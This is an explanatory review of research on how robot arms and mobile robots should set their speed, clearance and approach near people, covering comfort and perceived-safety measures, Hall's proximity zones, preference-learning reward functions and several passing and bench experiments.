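# How fast and how close a robot should move near people: comfort, safety and learned preferences

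## Comfort, safety and preference in a workspace shared with a robot

For most of their history, industrial robot arms have worked behind fences that kept people out of their reach. Manufacturers now also sell smaller, lighter and slower arms, called collaborative robots or cobots, which work next to people without a barrier. Mobile robots carry goods along corridors where people walk. Whoever programs these robots has to decide how they should move when someone is near. That decision depends partly on the physics of collisions and partly on how fast people want a robot to go and how close they want it to come, which varies from person to person.

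Take a worker at a bench who is fitting small parts into a housing. A robot arm stands across the bench. Every half minute it picks up a part on the worker's left, carries it across and sets it down on the right, while the worker's eyes are on the job. The programmer has three things to choose:

- **Speed.** A fast arm delivers more parts per hour and gives the worker less time to see it coming.
- **Separation distance**, the shortest distance between any part of the robot and any part of the person at a given moment. At the bench this is usually the gap between gripper and forearm. The direct path runs close to the worker's hands, and a detour costs time.
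- **Approach side**, the side of a person or obstacle on which the robot comes or passes (front, back, left, right, near or far). The arm can come from the front, in plain view, or from the side of the hand that is busy.

A mobile robot in a corridor raises the same three choices. Researchers usually measure closeness there by passing distance, the smallest distance between a walking person and the robot as they pass. Some measure it between centres and others between edges, and the two results can differ by about half a metre.

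Researchers have built set-ups similar to the bench. In *Workspace Sharing with Proximity-Aware Robots* (Borelli, Morandini and colleagues, 2025), an operator and a cobot inspected and assembled a car door side by side. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022), 48 people sat at a table and sorted screws and small shapes with one hand while a robot arm carried cubes past them.

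### Five terms and where they come apart

*Physical safety* means that the robot's motion keeps the risk of injury within an accepted limit. *Perceived safety* is how safe a person believes they are near the robot, whatever the real risk. *Comfort* is how at ease a person reports feeling with the robot's motion. A *preference* is the motion a person would choose from several, or the rule behind such choices. *Acceptability* is whether people are willing to work with or near a robot that moves in a given way.

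Researchers do not consistently distinguish between comfort, safety and preference. One common definition of perceived safety, which Tusseyeva and colleagues adopt, includes both the person's comfort and their sense of danger. The distinctions still matter because a robot's motion can rate well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a light robot arm slowly moves towards a worker and stops ten centimetres from their sleeve. At that speed it could not bruise anyone, but the worker may jump if they look up from a screw and find it there. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, call this an involuntary motion, which is a sudden uncontrolled movement by a person who is startled or surprised. They treat it as a hazard in itself because a hand that jerks away can hit something, so a robot motion too gentle to injure anyone directly may still cause harm by startling them.

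A worker can also feel comfortable near a robot that is unsafe. For example, a smooth, unhurried arm might carry a sharp-edged metal part past a worker's wrist all day, until the worker stops noticing the edge, which could still cut. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, point to a parallel from road safety: crash rates rose among new drivers who had learned to handle skids, perhaps because the training made them feel safer and take more risks. Nobody has shown the same effect at a robot bench, but the parallel is a reason not to treat a high comfort rating as evidence of low risk.

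Perceived safety and comfort can also differ. A worker may be certain that the arm will never touch them and still dislike its noise and the shadow that crosses their hands every thirty seconds. The same worker might rate the slow arm most comfortable but choose the fast one, because waiting for parts puts them behind. Preference also differs from acceptability, because a preference only ranks the options. Someone who prefers that the robot take a detour rather than the direct path may be willing to work beside it in both cases, or may find both unacceptable.

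Tusseyeva and colleagues found that people can feel safer with some robot arm motions than others even when all of them meet the same physical safety requirement. All four motions in their experiment obeyed speed and separation monitoring, a safety method in which the robot slows or stops so that it can always halt before touching a person. When participants ranked the motions from safest (1) to least safe (4), an arm that kept to a fixed path got a mean rank of 2.15, and one that kept replanning its path got 2.77. In a variant of the fixed path, the arm also slowed down whenever the participant's heart rate rose. Participants' ratings of how safe they felt were lower with this variant, at 4.08 on a five-point scale compared with 4.31 for the original. The experimenters suspect that the more frequent stops made people nervous. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, so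 it is better evidence that slowing down failed to help than that it did harm.

### How researchers measure comfort

The survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) sorts methods for assessing perceived safety into questionnaires, physiological measurements, observations of behaviour and input devices that a person operates while the robot moves.

Questionnaires are the most direct measure. The Godspeed perceived-safety scale, the most widely used, asks people to place their emotional state between pairs of words: anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, quiescent or surprised. Molan and colleagues thought this too narrow and built a twelve-item scale of perceived danger, which covers emotions, exposure to injury, how menacing the robot seems and how alert the person feels they must be. In two online experiments, participants watched videos of robots, filled in both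 scales and ranked the robots by danger or by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better than Godspeed did. In an in-person test of the new scale, which runs from 1 to 6, 21 people rated a four-legged robot at 2.09 when it walked at 0.5 m/s and at 2.37 when it walked at 2 m/s.

A single rating given after a trial covers several minutes, so it can hide a brief bad moment. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) addresses this by asking about each segment of a trial separately. The order in which people meet the motions also affects ratings. In the bench experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues, felt safety averaged 3.91 for the first motion a person met and 4.27 for the second, regardless of which motions they were. That gap is larger than the one between the two fixed-path motions. The researchers used every possible order equally often, which cancels the effect. If everyone sees the motions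 in the same order, researchers cannot separate the quality of a motion from the effect of familiarity.

Many studies add the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025) lists its six dimensions as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. None of them is about danger or closeness, so the index can stay flat while people's opinion of the robot changes. This happened in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026), in which 111 people judged four ways an arm could avoid them. Mean workload was between 2.38 and 2.56 in all four conditions, and neither the arm's speed profile nor its clearance had a significant effect on it. On scales made of opposed adjectives, the same people rated an arm that slowed down while avoiding them as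 more hesitant, weaker and rougher than one that sped up. Lopez and colleagues present this as a finding about acceptability, but the evidence is indirect because neither the index nor the adjective scales measured willingness to work with the robot.

Measuring bodily signals should not interrupt the work or depend on what people choose to report. The usual signals are heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and pupil size. All of them also respond to things other than the robot. Tusseyeva and colleagues dropped skin conductance after preliminary trials because it rose steadily as people worked with their hands. Average heart rate over four minutes did not differ between the four motions, although the rankings did, but an average that long would also hide a brief fright. Even a clear correlation can be hard to interpret. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot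 collaboration in construction* (2025) cites a virtual-reality bricklaying experiment in which skin conductance rose with trust in the robot, which makes it harder to treat a rise as a sign of stress.

Pupil size can also be a misleading measure of discomfort. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked towards 41 seated people with its arms either down or stretched forward to various lengths. People were most comfortable when the arms were down. But in the larger of two rooms, their pupils opened wider when the arms were down than when they were fully stretched, the opposite of what would happen if wider pupils indicated discomfort. This may be because people let the robot walk further when its arms were down, which gave their pupils more time to reach a high peak.

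In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from eye-tracking data whether 19 people were comfortable while chatting with a humanoid robot. Their best model labelled 67% of the recordings correctly. The reported precision and recall imply that the more common label applied to about 64% of recordings, so always guessing that label would have been nearly as accurate.

The remaining kind of evidence is behaviour, such as how far a walker steps aside for a robot or where a seated person stops one. People can act without translating a feeling into a number, but what they do also depends on what the surroundings allow. A walker in a narrow corridor cannot give a robot much room, and the worker at the bench can hardly step aside, only lean back or put off reaching for the next part. Gao and colleagues had people press a button to stop the robot when it reached the edge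 of what they found comfortable, in a room 2.5 m wide and in one 5 m wide. The stopping distance did not differ detectably between the rooms, but comfort ratings were slightly lower in the narrow room, and 36 of the 41 participants said they felt more constrained by the robot's closeness there.

The same experiment shows why it matters which points a distance is measured between. When the robot fully extended its arms, the stopping point moved back by 31 to 36 cm, measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair. But the hands reached 45 cm ahead of the torso, so measured to the nearest part of the robot, people let the hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let the torso.

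### Hall's zones

Much of the thinking about robots and distance starts from the work of the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the term *proxemics* in the 1960s for the study of how people use space. Hall drew on observations and interviews to describe four zones around a person. The intimate zone reaches to 0.45 m and is for embracing or whispering. The personal zone, for friends and family, extends to 1.2 m, and the social zone, for acquaintances, to about 3.6 m. The public zone is anything farther, such as the distance between a speaker and an audience. Hall did not mean these as strict limits and expected them to vary between cultures.

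Robot designers adopted the zones because they are simple and specify distances in numbers. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) objects that many studies still apply them to robots, although people's zones around a robot differ from their zones around each other and distance is not the only cause of discomfort. The evidence mostly supports this objection. Kirschner and colleagues cite experiments with a mechanical-looking robot in which 40% of participants were comfortable with it closer than 0.45 m, a distance people normally reserve for intimates. Perhaps those participants did not see the robot as a social being, and so did not experience its closeness as an intrusion.

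The comfort ratings that Kushina and colleagues collected do not follow Hall's boundaries either. On a ten-point scale, people rated their comfort with the humanoid at an average of 8.32 at 2 m, 7.71 at 1.5 m, 7.74 at 1 m and 7.64 at 0.5 m. The only visible drop is between 2 m and 1.5 m, inside the social zone, and ratings barely change across the 1.2 m boundary. This is weak evidence, since the group was small and everyone went from the farthest distance to the nearest, so growing familiarity may have masked a real decline. For mobile robots that pass people, researchers have measured comfort against distance directly, so there is less need to borrow Hall's zones.

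The zones are of little use at the bench because the worker and the arm have to reach into the same half metre of space. Nearly every useful motion enters the personal zone, and many enter the intimate one. A single radius around the worker also doesn't account for which part of the robot is near, how fast that part is moving or whether the worker can see it.

### From a reaction to a motion

To act on what people like, a robot's software needs it in a form that it can compute with. The starting point is the *trajectory*, a path together with its timing, so that it fixes position and speed at every moment. Two trajectories can follow the same line through the air and feel quite different, because one of them hurries over the worker's hands. A *feature* is a number computed from a trajectory, such as its duration or its closeness to an obstacle. A *reward function* is a formula that scores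 trajectories, so that a higher score means more preferred. In the simplest version it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose the direct path at the bench takes 4 seconds and comes within 20 cm of the worker's hands, while the detour takes 6 seconds and stays 50 cm away. Let the first feature be the duration in seconds, and the second the number of centimetres by which the arm falls short of a 60 cm gap, which is 40 for the direct path and 10 for the detour. For a worker with weights of −1 and −0.1, the detour scores higher, at −7 against −8 for the direct path. A second worker minds closeness half as much, with a weight of −0.05, so the direct path scores higher, at −6 against −6.5. In this version, learning a person's preferences means finding the weights that fit that person's choices. One set of weights will not suit everyone. Dinh,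 Oguz and colleagues (2019) note in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* that safety and comfort may require different things from person to person and from task to task.

A *constraint*, by contrast, is a condition every permitted motion must meet, however high its reward. If an arm taking the direct path at full speed would be unable to stop before touching the worker, a constraint rules out that motion, even if the worker would choose it. The replanning arm of Tusseyeva and colleagues combined a reward function with constraints. Twenty times a second, its software looked for the motion with the lowest cost (a cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed), based on factors such as the arm's distance from its goal and the speed of its joints. It considered only motions that stayed within the joints' limits, avoided fixed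 obstacles and satisfied speed and separation monitoring.

Other constraints come from power and force limiting, a safety method that allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Published safety standards describe both methods. A constraint can also be enforced after planning by a *safety filter*, software between the planner and the motors that changes or stops any command that would violate the constraint.

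Fitting an arm's motion to the worker at the bench takes several steps. The worker first reacts to the arm by giving a rating, pushing it away, choosing between two motions or saying "not so close". A learning program uses these reactions to build a model of the worker's preferences, often in the form of a reward function. A planner then searches for a trajectory that scores well under the model, and a safety check tests that trajectory against the constraints, however much the model predicts the worker will like it. Finally, the motors execute the motion while sensors follow the worker's hands in case they move somewhere the plan did not account for.

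## Distance and speed when a mobile robot passes a person

A person and a mobile robot pass each other in a corridor within a few seconds, so an experimenter can repeat the encounter dozens of times and change only the robot's speed or the width of the gap. With enough repetitions, the experimenter can plot comfort against distance and fit a formula that the robot's planner can use.

### How comfort rises with distance

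*The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in Eindhoven. In the first, 32 people walked along a taped line in a corridor 2.2 m wide while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove towards them at 0.35 m/s. It passed them at one of nine distances from 50 to 130 cm. After each pass, they rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The mean rating rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. Each extra 10 cm made a significant difference up to 90 cm, but not beyond that.

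These distances are between the centre of the robot and the centre of the person. Neggers and colleagues say that 80 cm between centres leaves about 36 cm between edges, so at 50 cm the gap between the robot and the person was roughly 6 cm.

The researchers described the ratings with an inverted Gaussian, a bell curve turned upside down:

C(d) = 1 + a₀(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here C is comfort and d is the passing distance. The curve starts at 1, the bottom of the scale, and rises by a₀ to level off at 1 + a₀. The width σ sets the distance over which comfort rises. Half of the rise is complete at 1.18σ and 90% at 2.15σ. A parabola and an exponential also fitted the data, but both can produce impossible negative ratings outside the measured range.

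The order of the trials complicates the fit. Everyone met the distances in the same sequence, growing step by step in the first half and shrinking in the second. Mean comfort was 6.19 while the gap was growing and 5.64 while it was shrinking. The fitted height is 5.71 and the width is 44.2 cm for the shrinking half, with a correction of −10.4 for the growing half. That correction reproduces the reported ratings only if it is added to σ, which gives a width of 33.8 cm. The formula then yields these values:

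| Distance between centres | Gap between edges (approx.) | Comfort, gap shrinking | Comfort, gap growing | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cm | 6 cm | 3.70 | 4.80 | 4.25 |
| 80 cm | 36 cm | 5.60 | 6.36 | 5.98 |
| 110 cm | 66 cm | 6.45 | 6.68 | 6.57 |

The averages are close to the measured means of 4.12 at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm. But the order effect is large enough to matter to a designer, because a comfort rating of 6 requires 69 cm on one curve and 90 cm on the other. Neggers and colleagues give 80 cm for that rating, though they acknowledge that they chose 6 arbitrarily. Pedestrians keep roughly the same distance from each other. The researchers suspect that people compared each pass with the one before. Boredom could also have lowered the ratings in the half of the experiment with shrinking distances, since it always came second.

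### Faster robots, and robots that overtake

For the second experiment, the researchers replaced Pepper with an industrial vehicle 48 cm wide and 1.21 m tall, and analysed ratings from 21 people. The vehicle drove at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 or 1.7 m/s, at distances of 60 to 120 cm (presumably also between centres). The order of the trials was largely random. In two thirds of them, the vehicle came towards the participant. In the rest, it started behind the participant and tried to overtake, always at one of the two higher speeds.

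Comfort again rose with distance, and it fell with speed. When Neggers and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each speed, the faster robots generally had lower and wider curves. A lower curve means that people remain less comfortable however much room the robot gives them, and a wider curve means that they need more room to get close to the maximum comfort for that speed. Each 10 cm added to σ increases the distance needed to reach 90% of that maximum by about 21 cm. If this pattern holds generally, giving people more room only partly makes up for driving faster.

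Between 0.8 and 1.7 m/s the height of the curve fell in an almost perfectly straight line, but at 0.35 m/s it was well below the extension of that line. At 60 cm people were most comfortable with the slowest robot, while beyond 80 cm they preferred 0.8 m/s. The researchers offer two explanations for the low height at 0.35 m/s. Participants often had to stand and wait for the slow robot to finish its run, which may have been awkward. They had also seen it drive much faster, so its slow speed may have seemed odd. In the first experiment, where 0.35 m/s was the only speed and a screen hid the last part of the robot's run, the height did fall on the line, which is consistent with either explanation. The width of the curve from that experiment did not match, though, so the result at 0.35 m/s is only partly explained.

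One sentence in the paper states that "a higher moving speed gives a higher comfort level", which is almost certainly a slip because it contradicts the paper's statistical tests, abstract and conclusion. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (2024) interprets the experiment as showing that faster robots are generally less comfortable at small distances, and mentions software that already uses the fitted curves to score how fast a robot passes people.

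People were less comfortable when the robot overtook them than when it passed them, with mean comfort scores of 4.55 and 5.51. Part of that gap comes from speed, because the passing average includes slow trials and the overtaking average doesn't, but overtaking scored lower even at the same speed. Neggers and colleagues think this is because people can see where an oncoming robot is heading but have to judge a robot behind them by ear. Participants also walked at about 1 m/s along a 4.5 m path, on which a robot moving at 1.25 m/s gains little more than a metre. The robot often never drew level, so in those trials people were rating a robot that followed them.

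The results are only weak evidence that people prefer a robot to pass on a particular side. In the first experiment, the side made no difference. In the second, people were slightly more comfortable when an oncoming robot passed on their right (5.62 against 5.39), and clearly more comfortable when a robot overtook on their left (4.89 against 4.21). Dutch traffic rules would explain the overtaking result but not the passing one, since oncoming traffic in the Netherlands passes on the left. Neggers and colleagues found a likelier cause in the tracking data. A fault, perhaps in a wheel, made the robot veer about 15 cm to its left over each run, and it veered towards the person in both of the less comfortable cases. Adding each trial's measured deviation to the analysis did not change the results, so if the fault did cause the differences, people may have been reacting more to the robot's heading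 than to the reduced distance.

In both experiments, the robot kept to its path whatever the person did. People might give better ratings to a robot that passes at the same distance but steers aside, because the movement suggests that it has detected them.

### Time to collision

Distance and speed together determine how long a person has before the robot reaches them. Jafari and Liu (2024), in *Pedestrians' safety using projected time-to-collision to electric scooters*, turned this into a single number. Projected time-to-collision is the distance between two moving parties divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking:

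PTTC = ‖p‖² / |p · v|

where p is their relative position and v their relative velocity. Unlike an ordinary time to collision, it has a value even when the two are going to miss each other. As they approach, it falls. Shortly before they pass, most of their motion carries them past each other, the distance shrinks more slowly and the number rises again. The minimum marks the tensest moment.

When a robot and a person approach each other on straight parallel lines a distance w apart, with a combined speed v, the minimum time to collision (their separation divided by the rate at which it shrinks) is 2w/v. If the person walks at 1.3 m/s and the lines are 0.8 m apart, the minimum is 0.59 seconds for a robot moving at 1.4 m/s and 0.39 seconds for one moving at 2.8 m/s. The faster robot would have to pass at 1.2 m to restore the minimum to 0.59 seconds.

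In an e-scooter study with only ten participants, a curve based on the minimum projected time-to-collision accounted for 82% of the variation in pedestrians' discomfort when rider and pedestrian faced each other. When the scooter came from behind, there was no reliable relation, presumably because the pedestrian could not see it. Projected time-to-collision is therefore unlikely to help predict discomfort during overtaking, the case in which Neggers and colleagues found people least comfortable.

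Jafari, Nguyen and Liu tested it on robots in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters*. A robot drove towards each of 32 volunteers in a corridor 3.2 m wide, steered around them and returned to the middle. The volunteers believed that the robot was driving itself, but a person was driving it by remote control. Each volunteer met it five times, sixteen of them at 1.4 m/s and the other sixteen at 2.8 m/s, which was faster than anything in the Eindhoven experiments.

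Mean comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but their test treats 158 trials from 32 people as separate observations. The gap also closed over time, which the overall averages don't show. On the first trial the two groups averaged 4.25 and 3.44, and on the fifth both averaged 3.81. Neither group's trend is significant by itself, so this change may be due to chance.

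People were markedly less comfortable when the robot came within about 0.5 m, as measured by its own sensors, and the researchers recommend staying outside that distance. They compared predictors of comfort using distance correlation, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect relation. Minimum projected time-to-collision was the strongest predictor at 0.27, followed by minimum distance at 0.22 and speed at 0.21. Its lead is small, and none of the three predicts much alone. Sideways distance and the sharpness of the robot's turn had no significant relation with comfort.

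### What an odds ratio of 3.67 means

The researchers then combined all six of their measurements. They gave each one between 0 and 2 points according to how comfortable people had been in that range, and predicted comfort whenever the total reached 4. They counted a person as comfortable if the rating was 4 or 5. The results for 145 trials were:

| | Actually comfortable | Actually uncomfortable |
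| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted comfortable | 64 | 18 |
| Predicted uncomfortable | 31 | 32 |

The odds of comfort were 64 to 18, or 3.56, when the model predicted "comfortable", and 31 to 32, or 0.97, when it predicted "uncomfortable". Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 3.67.

Comfort was 1.6 times as likely after a favourable prediction as after an unfavourable one (78% against 49%), not 3.67 times. The predictor was right in 66% of trials, but always guessing "comfortable" would have done about as well, since 66% of the trials were comfortable. It is more useful for ranking, because it can help a planner choose which of two paths is more likely to be comfortable. This advantage is probably overstated, since the researchers tested the predictor on the same trials they had used to build it.

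*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) added trials in which the robot steered itself, apparently with the same 32 people. One navigation program steered the robot as if people pushed it away, more strongly the closer it came. Another made the push depend on projected time-to-collision. People rated the second program more comfortable (median 4 against 3). However, with that program the robot also drove more slowly and kept a larger minimum distance (0.99 m against 0.73 m), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using time-to-collision.

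When this better program was compared with the human operator at 1.4 m/s, people were, surprisingly, more comfortable with the operator's driving, even though the program left them more time, drove more slowly near them and kept about the same distance. They also rated the operator's driving as smoother, with a median of 5 against 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that smoothness matters in its own right, but they don't yet know which features of a motion make it feel smooth.

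### When a robot comes too close

In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) studied how people behave when a robot or another person comes close. They had 85 people search a "Where's Waldo" poster for characters, some of whom the experimenters had secretly removed. After a minute, either a person or a 1.4 m tall robot approached them from the right at 0.4 or 1.0 m/s and tried to enter their intimate zone. Two coders scored the participants' reactions from video.

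People reacted less to the robot than to the person, averaging 9.71 and 11.26 respectively on summed scores that could range from 3 to 15. They showed fewer signs of unease with the robot, such as surprise or restlessness, but also fewer signs of friendliness, such as a pleasant expression. They stepped away from both about equally. So the result is better evidence of a weaker social response to a robot than of greater comfort with its closeness.

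Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a robot for not knowing the rules, as they would a small child. Another possibility is that people heard the robot's motors as it approached, while the human intruder wore flat shoes and approached quietly. Approach speed had no significant effect on reactions to the robot, but this is weak evidence against an effect, because the researchers calculate that they would have needed 136 participants to reliably detect a medium-sized one.

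They then tested the idea about noise on 80 other people, who knew that a robot would approach. People found an added engine sound more helpful for anticipating the robot when its volume rose and fell with the robot's speed (3.35 out of 5) than when the volume stayed constant (2.73). They also liked the robot better with the varying sound. Whether the robot accelerated gently or abruptly made no detectable difference to their ratings. None of these experiments included an overtaking robot with such a sound, although the sound might help most there.

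### Encounters on video and in person

All the results so far come from real encounters, but researchers often use videos because they are cheaper and let people judge fast robots without risk. In *No Need for Speed?*, Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) used both methods to test a delivery robot at seven speeds from 1 to 7 mph (0.45 to 3.1 m/s). In the video version, 74 people watched footage from a camera that moved towards the robot at a slow walking pace, and pressed a button when they would have stepped aside. In the live version, 26 people stood in the corridor and stepped through an open door when the robot felt too close. (These participant numbers come from the article's main text; its abstract gives 48 and 11.) Participants rated their comfort on a seven-point scale.

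| Robot speed | Stepped aside at, video | Stepped aside at, live | Comfort, video | Comfort, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 m/s | 5.05 m | 1.48 m | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| 0.89 m/s | 5.28 m | 2.02 m | 5.58 | 5.77 |
| 1.34 m/s | 6.38 m | 2.40 m | 5.40 | 5.31 |
| 1.79 m/s | 7.36 m | 3.15 m | 4.98 | 4.27 |
| 2.24 m/s | 8.07 m | 3.36 m | 4.46 | 3.31 |
| 2.68 m/s | 8.75 m | 4.30 m | 3.88 | 3.27 |
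| 3.13 m/s | 9.12 m | 4.56 m | 3.57 | 2.84 |

Both versions show that people want more room and feel less comfortable as the robot speeds up, but the amounts differ. Viewers stepped aside with the robot two to three times as far away as people in the corridor did. The moving camera explains only part of this gap, since at 1.79 m/s viewers pressed the button when the robot was 2.8 seconds away, while people in the corridor left with 1.8 seconds to spare. But comfort fell further in the corridor than on video. A designer who relied on the videos would have the robot signal too early and would underestimate how unpleasant a fast robot is.

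For the live encounters, Song and colleagues fitted a straight line that gives a distance of 0.93 m plus the distance the robot travels in 1.2 seconds. People were standing still, so this is roughly how much warning they wanted. The line accounts for only a third of the variation in their choices, so individual differences may be large.

In both versions, people felt safest at 0.45 m/s but were slightly more comfortable at 0.89 m/s. Song and colleagues did not test this small difference, but it resembles the odd result for the slowest robot in Eindhoven. Several viewers who preferred fast robots said the slow ones felt weird or seemed broken. When choosing among the seven videos, people most often picked 2.24 m/s, well above the speed they had rated most comfortable. The average choice was 1.6 m/s, a little faster than a normal walk.

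If people step aside when a robot is 2 to 5 m away, a robot that gives way should start moving over before then. *Look Further* (2026) supports this with a pilot experiment, though it had only ten participants. A hidden operator drove a delivery robot towards them in a straight corridor. They felt less safe when it swerved abruptly at 2 or 4 m. They generally gave the lowest ratings to a robot that stopped in front of them. They liked it best when the robot started in the middle of the corridor and moved to the side, so the developers programmed it to begin moving over at 8 m.

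## Speed and clearance of a robot arm working beside a person

A robot arm at a bench stays within the worker's reach for the whole shift, whereas a pedestrian meets a delivery robot for a few seconds. The pedestrian usually sees the robot coming and can step aside, but the worker is watching the task and has to stop working to move away. The arm's motions are also short and frequent. In the bench experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues, an arm on a fixed path took about 20 seconds to carry a cube past the participant, and one that replanned its path took about 12, so people sat through roughly 12 to 20 passes in each four-minute session.

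After many passes, a worker knows roughly where the arm will go and when, and may stop watching it until it does something different. The regularity of the motion may therefore affect comfort, along with speed and clearance (the distance the arm keeps from a person as it moves).

### Early experiments

Kato and Arai, in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, measured physiological signs of emotional stress in people doing assembly work with an industrial robot. These signs increased when the robot approached faster or came closer. Arai, Kato and Fujita reported similar results in 2010, using skin potential (a voltage on the skin that changes with sweating). They recommended that the robot stay more than 2 m from the worker, which is impossible for an arm that shares a bench. Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues (2022), in *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration*,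 point out that the 2010 experiment had few participants, who did not actively work with the robot. The 2010 participants were also more stressed when they had no information about how fast the robot would move, which was early evidence that speed itself may not be the only cause of stress.

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a joint task with an arm that took the shortest path and with one that planned its path around what the person was about to do. The human-aware arm kept 15.1% farther away, yet people finished the task 5.57% faster with it. The shortest path loses time when a person is in the way. With the human-aware arm, the robot stood idle 17.3% less, and person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more. People also felt safer and more comfortable, but the path, the clearance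 and the amount of waiting all changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them made people more comfortable.

### Speeding up and slowing down near a person

Lopez and colleagues varied speed and clearance separately. Their 111 participants were not robot experts, and most were young (average age 25). Each experienced four versions of an arm that avoided people while it worked. A camera tracked the person's hand, software predicted where the hand would go next, and the arm moved around it with a short or long clearance. The planner accepted only motions that let the arm stop before a collision.

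The researchers had planned to compare a low speed limit with a high one, but the user study ended up comparing an arm that slowed down while avoiding the person with one that sped up. The results therefore do not show whether people prefer a fast arm or a slow one.

Neither factor affected workload, but the speed profile changed people's impressions of the robot, which they gave on four-point scales between opposed adjectives:

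| Scale, from low to high | Slowed, short clearance | Slowed, long clearance | Sped up, short clearance | Sped up, long clearance | Effect of speed profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident to hesitant | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.25 | 2.23 | p < 0.001 |
| Strong to weak | 2.03 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 1.94 | p = 0.001 |
| Smooth to rough | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.26 | p = 0.037 |
| Authoritarian to polite | 2.88 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 3.02 | not significant |

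People also judged the accelerating arm more solid (p = 0.029). These effects are modest. Confidence ratings differed by about 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 1, and smoothness ratings differed by only about 0.1. Since the researchers tested ten scales, a p-value near 0.03 could easily occur by chance. The results for confidence and strength would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but those for smoothness and solidity would not.

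Clearance had no significant effect on any scale, although people tended to find the arm slightly more polite when it stayed farther away (p = 0.08). Lopez and colleagues describe the clearances only as short and long, so it is hard to know whether participants could have noticed the difference.

An arm can seem confident and strong and still make people uneasy, so these impressions do not measure perceived safety. Of the ten scales, the closest to perceived safety was whether the robot inspired confidence, and the researchers do not list it among those that changed. They leave perceived safety and trust for future work.

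A virtual-reality experiment seems at first to contradict the preference for acceleration. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality*, Hansen, Vinther and colleagues (2018) had 15 people act as butchers while a large simulated industrial robot brought them pieces of pork to cut. The robot used one of two speed profiles, which differed only in the last stretch before it stopped. Let d be the remaining distance, in the simulation's units, and v₀ the speed the robot would otherwise have had:

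| Remaining distance | Abrupt profile | Gradual profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d > 2 | v₀ | v₀ |
| 1 < d ≤ 2 | 0.85 v₀ | (d²/4) v₀ |
| d ≤ 1 | 0.85 v₀ | 0.25 v₀ |

People rated the gradual profile as safer and said it made the robot's stopping point easier to predict. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and many participants had trouble telling the profiles apart. The gradual profile was the slower of the two over about 92% of the last stretch, so people may simply have preferred a slower robot. Hansen and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker because the robot was virtual and could not hurt anyone.

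The two studies are compatible because the virtual robot was approaching the person, while the arm in the study by Lopez and colleagues was moving out of the way. Predictability could explain both results. People can more easily see where a robot will stop if it brakes steadily as it arrives, whereas an arm that slows down halfway through an evasive movement might be about to stop, wait or carry on. Lopez and colleagues did not ask how predictable their arm was, so testing this explanation requires other experiments.

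### Does predictability explain the difference?

For *How motion planning affects human factors in human-robot collaboration* (2020), Beschi, Faroni and colleagues ran two experiments with 32 people at a pilot plant of Italy's National Research Council. In one, people carried screws to an arm that performed ten pick-and-place movements. Halfway through, the arm switched from high acceleration and low top speed to low acceleration and high top speed, or the reverse. Only 22% to 28% of people noticed a change when each movement still took the same time, compared with 81% when the time changed. The few who noticed a change when the time stayed the same all preferred low acceleration with a high top speed.

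This suggests that people who are busy with a task pay more attention to an arm's rhythm than to its speed at any moment. The result is weaker evidence about comfort, since people who don't notice a change may still be uncomfortable. Three quarters of the participants also had more than six months' experience with robots.

In the other experiment, people unscrewed parts while the arm worked nearby on its own task. The arm occasionally changed its path for 16 of them, and its speed and acceleration for another 16. It hindered six people in the first group (37.5%) and three in the second (18.8%). Beschi and colleagues conclude that path changes are more disruptive, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

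They also conclude that people absorbed in their work overestimate how far away the arm is. The gripper came within about 40 cm, and according to the article's text, people tended to think of it as far away. But in the printed table, most people answered that the robot was not far from them. The text and table agree only if the table's "yes" and "no" columns are swapped, so this finding needs confirmation.

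*Learning Intention Aware Online Adaptation of Movement Primitives* (Koert, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2019) compared ways for a robot arm to avoid a person. In the study, 25 people without robotics expertise assembled parts while the arm refilled one of their boxes. The arm either ignored them, changed its path to avoid them, or kept to its path but slowed down and stopped when it predicted a collision. When asked which version had made them most uncomfortable, 52% named the one that slowed and stopped, 32% the one that ignored them, and 4% the one that changed its path.

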